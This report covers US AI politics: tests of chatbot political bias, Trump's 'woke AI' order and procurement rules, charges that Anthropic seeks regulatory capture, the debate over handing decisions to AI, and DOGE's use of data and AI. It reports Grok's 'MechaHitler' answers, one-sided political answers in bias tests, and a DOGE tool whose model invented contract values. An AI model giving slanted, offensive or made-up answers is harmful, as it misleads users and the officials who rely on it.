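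The companies' own tests have produced more favorable results. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage and opinions presented as the model's own. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics, so that figure reveals little about its answers to those that are.

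Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as for an essay defending Republican health policy and another defending the Democratic alternative. It checked whether each model handled both requests equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

Grok did very well on Anthropic's test and badly on Hall's, probably because the tests measured different things. Anthropic mostly measured whether a model would help both sides equally when asked, while Hall's respondents judged what a model said when nobody had asked it to take a side. A chatbot could write excellent essays for both parties and still favour one of them in its ordinary answers.

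Hall objects that companies should not grade themselves, and that AI graders often disagree with the public about what is slanted. Anthropic, which used Claude as its main grader, found that Claude's grades for even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This shows that the AI graders are consistent, but they could still miss the same kinds of slant.

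The Washington Post's June 2026 test got the most attention. Schaul used questions from the 2025 study, told each model to answer in at most 30 words, and recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the left-only share at 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

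The LessWrong essay repeated the experiment and then removed its restrictions one after another:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Repeat with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

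The last row leaves out any question where fewer than 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, but the Post counted "no" as a left-wing answer.

Mentioning both sides is also a weak test, since a model could do so every time and still always prefer the left. The essay therefore used two newer AI models to look for subtler preferences, and they found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. The lean persisted under the fairer conditions, but its size depended greatly on how the question was asked.

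Quizzes that place a model on a political map also have problems. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models scored as more culturally progressive than openly available ones. They argue that a single left–right score is not enough. A score near the centre may also mean little. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the smallest models often score there because they barely respond to the questions' content.

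The evidence supports conservatives' claim that chatbots lean left. It gives much less support to the idea that companies are pushing a political programme, since even chatbots built for conservatives lean left in some tests. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's test.

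### David Sacks and "Orwellian AI"

David Sacks, then still Trump's AI adviser, argued on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast that "woke AI" was too mild a term. The episode is dated 3 November (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him as saying it "somehow trivializes" the problem. Sacks preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that lies, distorts its answers and "rewrites history in real time to serve a current political agenda".

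Sacks considers the kind of control in George Orwell's novel *1984*, where a ruling party controls people partly by rewriting the past, a more realistic danger than the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. A company could change its chatbot's account of an event without anybody noticing, because the chatbot writes a new answer for each person. Bias in a newspaper is easier to detect, since old copies survive and readers can compare the paper with its rivals.

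In Orwell's novel, however, the government does the lying, and Sacks was more explicit about the danger from government in May 2026. Benzinga's *David Sacks backs Elon Musk on AI bias, warns systems could lie* reports that he saw the biggest danger in a government that uses AI to "surveil us, control us, censor us", and warned against a "marriage of government and corporate power around AI". Progressives have much the same fear about the Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry.

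Sacks has also linked woke AI to state regulation. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and said it wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains that Anthropic had backed a California law requiring large AI companies to publish their safety protocols. Such a requirement is very different from dictating a chatbot's political views. Dario Amodei replied that several studies had found Anthropic's models not to be "uniquely politically biased", which does not rule out some bias.

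### What the order and the memo require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
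- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The second principle forbids developers only from intentionally adding partisan judgements, so it may not cover a slant that comes from the training data. The order also lets companies meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. If a company breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model.

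The order gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write detailed guidance. The office issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* reported that the word "woke" appears only in the memo's citation of the order's title, and described the memo as reading more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts.

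Agencies must ask every company that offers an LLM for four things: its policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and performs, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for:

- the system prompt, particularly what it tells the model to do when facts are disputed;
- the kinds of answers that the company's filters block;
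- the results and methods of the company's own bias tests;
- any training or development that took place abroad;
- any changes the company made to satisfy a government other than the US federal government.

The last item could cover changes made for an American state as well as for the European Union or China. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers, set by training, that make up the model.

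The memo exempts national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. Agencies need only check free open-source models before using them.

New contracts had to include the principles immediately. Where practicable, agencies also had to amend existing contracts before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report biased answers. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

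### What happened after the deadline

Two weeks after the March deadline, Hickok (2026) argued in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the memo had little force. It let companies test their own models without requiring an independent check of the results. Most of the leading developers already had federal contracts, which could escape the new terms for months. Users' complaints would mostly go to the company, which could decide whether to act. A White House official had told senators that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign that the administration had imposed any.

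The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted standard contract language based on the principles. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, called the draft unworkable. The group said that LLMs give probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable" effort. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of a later draft.

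The industry got much of what it wanted. GSA issued the final clause around the start of October, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that GSA removed the list of principles and most references to them. Companies must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and hand over documents about the principles if asked. The government still "reserves the right" to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was.

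By contrast, the Pentagon has, at least on paper, required military buyers to follow the White House's directives. The memo of 20 October that sets this requirement, described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), also gives buyers model contract terms for enforcing the principles, whose wording they may adapt to the risks of each purchase. The national security exemption covers only particular systems, so the Pentagon must still apply the principles to everything else it buys.

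### Who decides what is neutral?

Critics of the order object mainly that it lets the government define neutrality. The order does not define "ideological dogma," and its only example comes from the left. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could decide that certain content is ideological and refuse to work with a company that allows it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks GSA's shorter clause reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. A future Democratic president could use the same wording against a different set of dogmas.

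Neutrality is also hard to define. In the Post's test, Gemini went so far in presenting both sides that it offered an argument for military conquest, which no other model did. Hall recalls that in 2024 Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more. Google quickly fixed that answer. An extremely neutral model can fail the order's truth-seeking principle, so somebody has to decide which questions have a settled answer and which are matters of opinion.

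Supporters reply that the order applies only to what the government buys. Its text calls for officials to be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work when companies sell them to private customers. Supporters argue that any customer can refuse a product it considers biased, and that a company that dislikes the government's terms can sell to other customers.

This reply is fairly strong as long as companies can give the government its own version. They often can. Westwood and colleagues found that just telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted. The reply is weaker if a company finds it easier to change the model for everybody. Federal contracts may also be worth more to companies than the fees. xAI agreed to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency and OpenAI signed a $1 contract, so they presumably wanted something else, such as influence or future business. An administration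 could use that to pressure them. Trump has already called Anthropic "woke" in a dispute over military uses of its models, which suggests the label can be applied to more than slanted answers.

### Grok and the same fear on the left

Musk promotes Grok as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" AI. In 2025, the chatbot brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, appeared to question the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and, in July, called itself "MechaHitler". Hall blames the last episode on hasty changes that Musk pushed through. Musk's critics saw his politics in these answers, though Hall's account doesn't prove that he wanted any of them.

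Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, complained that some labs release "bots that sometimes go full-fascist" and called this "a choice". Conservatives make the same complaint about different companies, those in San Francisco. They say a few people with extreme views control a machine that talks to millions.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* offers some support for the worry about Grok. It tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as power shifted in Washington. Yet owners seem to have less control than either side fears. In the Post's test a year after "MechaHitler", Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Rozado showed that it is easy to push a model in a chosen direction, but making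 one reliably conservative without making it offensive seems much harder.

Grok also gave the left a reason to invoke Trump's order. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's, told the budget office that buying Grok violated the order because the model was "neither objective nor neutral". The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. By March 2026, the model was available on the Pentagon's AI platform, which more than 3 million military and civilian staff could use. Critics of the order had warned that officials would apply it selectively, and the government's continued use of Grok is their best evidence so far.

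## The charge that safety rules would hand AI to a few licensed labs

Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, two of the best-known critics of woke AI, also fear that the government will shield a few large AI companies from competition and control them in return. Libertarians and technology investors have made this charge since 2023, first against Joe Biden's administration and later mostly against Anthropic.

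### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were building "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Companies had to tell the government about:

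- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from intruders;
- who held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until the department chose its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ calculations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to train a model that reached the 10²⁶ threshold.

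These rules did not require a company to get a licence, pass a test or wait for approval before releasing a model. But they were compulsory, and Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

Critics have a better argument when they say that stricter rules might have followed. A speaker in The Ringer's *American democracy as we know it might not survive this technology* (2026) thinks people exaggerate how much Biden's team regulated, but that it was putting up "scaffolding" for much stricter rules under a second Biden term or a Harris presidency. Once an agency has a list of the companies above a threshold, a later law could easily require them to ask for permission.

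Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Under the text in the Federal Register, this does not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the clause responds to concerns raised during drafting. But developers and the government jointly choose which "trusted partners" get early access, so officials could still favour some companies without licensing any.

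### What Andreessen says officials told him

Andreessen has described his meetings with the Biden administration several times. In July 2024, when he and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, he said officials had compared AI to nuclear physics. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), he quoted them as saying that the government had "classified whole entire areas of physics" and could do the same to any area of mathematics that worried it.

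That November, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings in the spring of 2024. In Grabien's transcript, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he says officials wanted "full government control" of a small number of large companies and told him "don't even start startups". MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI czar Sacks blasts Biden ties* (2026) quotes another version, in which officials planned to wrap "two or three big companies" in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did.

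The last two versions make the same central claim, but the officials' exact words matter a great deal. According to Andreessen on Rogan's show, they said both that start-ups could not succeed and that the government would not permit them to. The second statement is a threat, but the first could be a prediction about the cost of computing power.

TechCrunch (2024) points out that we don't know whom he met or how they would remember the conversation. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the two investors as saying they met Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, among others, but the quote does not identify who made the alarming remarks.

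Andreessen also had reasons to tell the story. His firm had invested in AI start-ups including xAI, Mistral AI and Character.AI. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. This doesn't mean he made the story up, and a start-up investor would be likely to hear such a warning.

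Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also met administration officials, and in TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, he says he heard nothing like what Andreessen described. But OpenAI would probably have been one of the "two or three big companies", so Altman had less to fear from such a plan and officials had no reason to warn him off.

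Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, gave the closest thing to an answer from the officials' side when the journalist Ezra Klein raised Andreessen's criticism of the administration. In the exchange excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, Buchanan says that governments should understand a technology before they act on it, and that Biden's team built institutions so that its successors could decide how to regulate. This is more consistent with the text of the order than with a plan to ban start-ups. But Buchanan was defending the policy in general and did not say whether anyone had made the remarks.

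Republicans also suspected that the companies had influenced Biden's policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that outside organisations had placed AI fellows in federal agencies, and that these fellows advanced the "anti-competitive agenda" of large AI companies. The newspaper cautions that officials' ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated the officials' opinions.

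Anthropic later hired Buchanan and two other members of Biden's AI staff, according to a Semafor report cited in the LessWrong post *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*. This gave the company's critics another reason for suspicion, and in March 2026 Sacks connected the hires with Andreessen's story. Companies often hire former officials for their expertise and contacts, so the hires are weak evidence of an earlier bargain.

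### How rules can protect the companies they regulate

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies, so they lobby hard for it, while the cost is spread across so many customers that each loses too little to fight back. Companies particularly value rules that keep out new competitors, such as licences.

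Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules win public support. In a 1983 article, he described laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops were shut. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, using Prohibition as his example. According to Fortune (2023), his Baptists are people who sincerely want to make AI safe, and his bootleggers are companies that want protection from competitors.

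Yandle's account doesn't require anyone to lie or the two groups to conspire. One company could even play both roles, if its employees sincerely fear AI and it profits from the rules they propose.

Safety rules can favour large companies because a fixed cost is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year for testing, lawyers and paperwork. For a company with annual revenue *R*, the cost is a share of $10 million ÷ *R*. Now suppose lawmakers exempt companies with revenue below $500 million. The figures in the table are invented except for Anthropic's revenue, which Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, puts at a pace of $65 billion a year in August 2026.

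| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |
| Growing challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Without the threshold, the start-up's burden is 3,250 times Anthropic's, but with it the start-up has a small advantage. The threshold doesn't help the challenger, which is much more likely than the start-up to become a serious rival and still pays over 100 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic. A company just below $500 million would also have a reason to stay there, because crossing the line would cost it 2% of its revenue.

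Which companies a rule covers also depends on what its threshold measures. A new company with rich investors might train a very powerful model before it had any customers. A revenue threshold would exempt that company, but a threshold based on computing power, like the one in Biden's order, would not.

Even so, $10 million would hardly decide who can compete at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A company that can raise that much can afford the paperwork. Licensing is much more dangerous to competition, because officials can refuse a licence or take so long to grant it that a company with only one product runs out of money. The fear of capture is a much stronger objection to licensing than to the reports that Biden required.

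### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

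Much of the argument was about SB 53, California's safety disclosure law. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark says Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard and supported the law only because Congress had not acted. He also argues that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem", and compares them to the labels on food and medicine.

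Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53. OpenAI said it could "live with" the bill, but only after it had passed. If the law had protected all the large labs from start-ups, more of them would probably have supported it. Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over its large rivals, for example if it already met most of the law's requirements and they did not.

Anthropic's defenders had interests too. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Dario Amodei replied to "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about encouraging AI's helpful uses and limiting its harmful ones. Albergotti (2025) writes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader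 AI safety concerns* that dismissing talk of safety as a commercial tactic is "a convenient line" for people who want faster AI development.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. Baker's claim is weak evidence because it is second-hand and he named no witnesses.

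In Kahn's account, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier labs "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but he disagreed that only one or a few companies would survive. He also said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

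Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the US state agencies that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait for testing while Chinese developers carried on without such limits. Sacks considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" and believes Amodei considers it too powerful to distribute.

Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. San Francisco restaurants must follow many rules, which big chains probably find easier than small owners do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants, so regulation does not have to destroy competition. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has only a few competitors, so losing one or two would matter much more. However, Sacks's objection about a queue applies to mandatory approval, and SB 53 requires disclosure rather than approval.

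### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026, the criticism of Anthropic turned to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than any person. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who described a consensus among "some employees" rather than a company policy.

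The argument for handing decisions to AI starts with cases such as self-driving cars. If statistics showed that these cars were safer than human drivers, people would have good reason to drive less. Supporters extend the argument to medicine and disaster prevention, where they think refusing better decisions from AI could become unethical.

Mills also collected past statements by Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead scientific research and give orders to human researchers. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps following values derived from humans. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions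 than AI.

Rivals took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also said that AI should not build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

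Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talk about human control while building much the same products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

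His distinction between governing and doing a task works well for driving a car but less well for distributing an economy's resources, which is a large part of what governments do. His essay offered having AI distribute resources as a possibility, not a proposal, so it does not show that he wants AI to rule.

The quarrel also left out the fact that companies can bias the AI they train, so people who hand decisions to it might be handing power to a company. Keeping "humans in control" would not prevent this concentration of power if the humans were a few executives.

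### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026). Its public shareholders have very little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
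|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

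Anthropic's founders control a share that would outvote all Class A shareholders combined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but they would keep their say over the controlling vote after doing so.

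Anthropic presents the trust as a check on commercial pressure. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's legal form also requires it to balance shareholders' profits against the benefit to humanity. Mowshowitz, however, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

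Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control could help Anthropic make expensive safety decisions that investors would resist, but it would also protect the founders from shareholders who thought they were being reckless. It is separate from regulatory capture, which concerns control of the government's rules. If those rules did favour Anthropic, though, much of the extra power would go to its seven founders.

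### How to tell capture from sincere concern

Much of what Anthropic does would make sense whether it sincerely fears AI or wants protection from rivals. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the company will not slow frontier development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A lab that sincerely feared AI might say this because a less careful rival would overtake it if it slowed down alone, but a rule that held back rivals would also appeal to a lab that wanted protection.

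Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic would seem more sincere if it supported a useful rule that cost it more than it cost its closest competitors, or opposed a rule that would keep competitors out without making AI safer. Its draft federal bill and political donations could provide further evidence. The exemptions for smaller companies count against the crudest version of Sacks's charge, though they would not help a challenger large enough to threaten Anthropic.

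The public arguments of 2025 and 2026 relied mostly on speeches, policy positions and anonymous sources. Internal documents could reveal more about motive. They would support Sacks if they showed employees discussing a safety rule mainly as a way to keep out rivals, and Amodei if they showed employees pressing for a rule after learning it would hurt the business.

Researchers could also measure the effects of the rules without determining anyone's motives. They could check whether fewer companies try to build frontier models after a law takes effect, and whether companies cluster just below its threshold. The rising cost of computing power could drive out competitors at the same time, making the law's effect hard to isolate, so researchers would need to compare similar companies above and below the threshold.

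The same tests apply to the people making the charge, because an industry can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that could gain from weaker rules, and Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that senior White House officials regularly make their first outside call to the firm when considering moves that could affect AI companies.

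## DOGE and the progressive fear of a tech oligarchy inside the state

Access like Andreessen Horowitz's strengthens the progressive fear of a tech oligarchy, in which the same few people have market power, government contracts, public data and a say in who regulates them.

Biden gave the best-known warning of a tech oligarchy in his farewell address on 15 January 2025, when he said that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America" and spoke of a "tech-industrial complex". Five days later, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai sat in front of several of Trump's cabinet nominees at the inauguration. Their attendance doesn't show who had power over whom. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison the year before, so some of the guests may have come to protect themselves rather than to gain influence.

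By June 2025, *Austerity Intelligence* (De Liban, 2025) had argued that the administration was giving "Big Tech oligarchs" lucrative contracts and that the president had appointed one of them to dismantle watchdogs. That appointee was Musk, who acted through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

### Who ran DOGE

Trump created DOGE by executive order on his first day back in office, officially to modernise the government's technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *DOGE* (2026) that DOGE had a central office under the president and teams inside the agencies. The order required agency heads to give the central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. Further orders in February 2025 gave the teams a role in cutting staff, regulations, contracts and grants.

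DOGE was a small organisation for such a large task. *How many worked for DOGE?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that at least 206 people worked for it. The full number is unknown because many agencies would not give the auditors figures.

Musk had spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and his rocket company SpaceX depended heavily on federal contracts. The White House told a court that he was a senior adviser with no formal authority over DOGE, and later named Amy Gleason as its acting administrator. But Trump told Congress in March 2025 that Musk headed it. That month, Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by helping to shut down the foreign aid agency USAID, because he was using the powers of a senior official without a proper appointment. An appeals court soon suspended the ruling.

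Newhouse reports in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (2026) that GAO could not verify that all DOGE staff had completed the steps they were supposed to take to guard against conflicts of interest. Congress therefore can't rule out that someone used a government post to help a company, though the finding doesn't show that anyone did.

### The data DOGE reached

GAO's audits give the best picture of DOGE's access, and it is a patchy one:

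| Agency | What DOGE's team could reach | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury's payments bureau | Broad access to information in three payment systems, January to April 2025 | Incomplete safeguards; one team member did not secure information properly |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Department of Education, the weather and oceans agency NOAA, Securities and Exchange Commission | More than 23 systems in total, some with personal information | Too few records to tell how much access the teams had |
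| Small Business Administration, Department of Veterans Affairs | Unknown | Neither agency answered GAO's questions about access |
| National Labor Relations Board | The team asked for access to personnel systems | No evidence of access between 16 April and 25 July 2025 |

DiMolfetta (2026) also reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all. The Treasury bureau had not carried out any of GAO's six recommendations by September 2026.

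GAO's apparently favourable result for the labour board covers a limited period. A whistleblower there had alleged that a large amount of data left the board's systems in early March 2025, before that period begins. The board denied that DOGE had access at the time.

The most serious allegations concern the Social Security Administration. In March 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander stopped DOGE's team from seeing records that identified individuals, and called its search for fraud a "fishing expedition". The Supreme Court lifted her ban in June while the case continued, with its three liberal justices dissenting.

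The agency's chief data officer then complained that DOGE members had put a copy of Numident, which lists all the Social Security numbers the government has issued, on a cloud server that lacked the monitoring it was supposed to have. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026) says a government court filing in January 2026 "seemingly confirmed" the complaint. According to Politico, the filing also disclosed that a DOGE member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to analyse voter rolls and overturn election results in some states.

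Another whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he kept Numident, and a file on more than 500 million living and dead people, on a thumb drive to use at a new private employer. The engineer supposedly expected a presidential pardon if this was illegal. The thumb-drive story remains an allegation, and American Oversight is a party to the dispute because it is suing the agency for records. Democrats in Congress have not learned much more. *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'* (Bracken, 2026) describes a July letter in which Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden demanded answers from the agency's head.

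If true, these allegations are close to what progressives fear, since they involve public data moving towards a private company and a political campaign, though they involve little AI.

### How DOGE used AI

DOGE officials said AI could find budget cuts, detect fraud, automate government tasks and judge whether a worker's job was "mission critical". They also gave about 1,500 federal workers a chatbot called GSAi.

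ProPublica examined a program that a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs had written, which used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without. The program gave the model only the first few pages of each contract, and the model often produced a made-up value for the contract. It listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. The department said staff reviewed the results before cancelling any contracts.

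Forethought warned that AI could replace the people who might refuse an order, but when officials resisted DOGE, the administration usually replaced them with other people. Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, left in February 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to records, and the administration replaced her with Leland Dudek, a mid-level official who had helped DOGE's team. A better model might have made DOGE's cuts faster or more accurate, but the power to make them came from the president.

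Ideas about AI may have mattered more than the tools themselves. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* argues that grand expectations for AI helped drive DOGE. An official who expects AI to soon do most government work will worry less about losing experienced staff.

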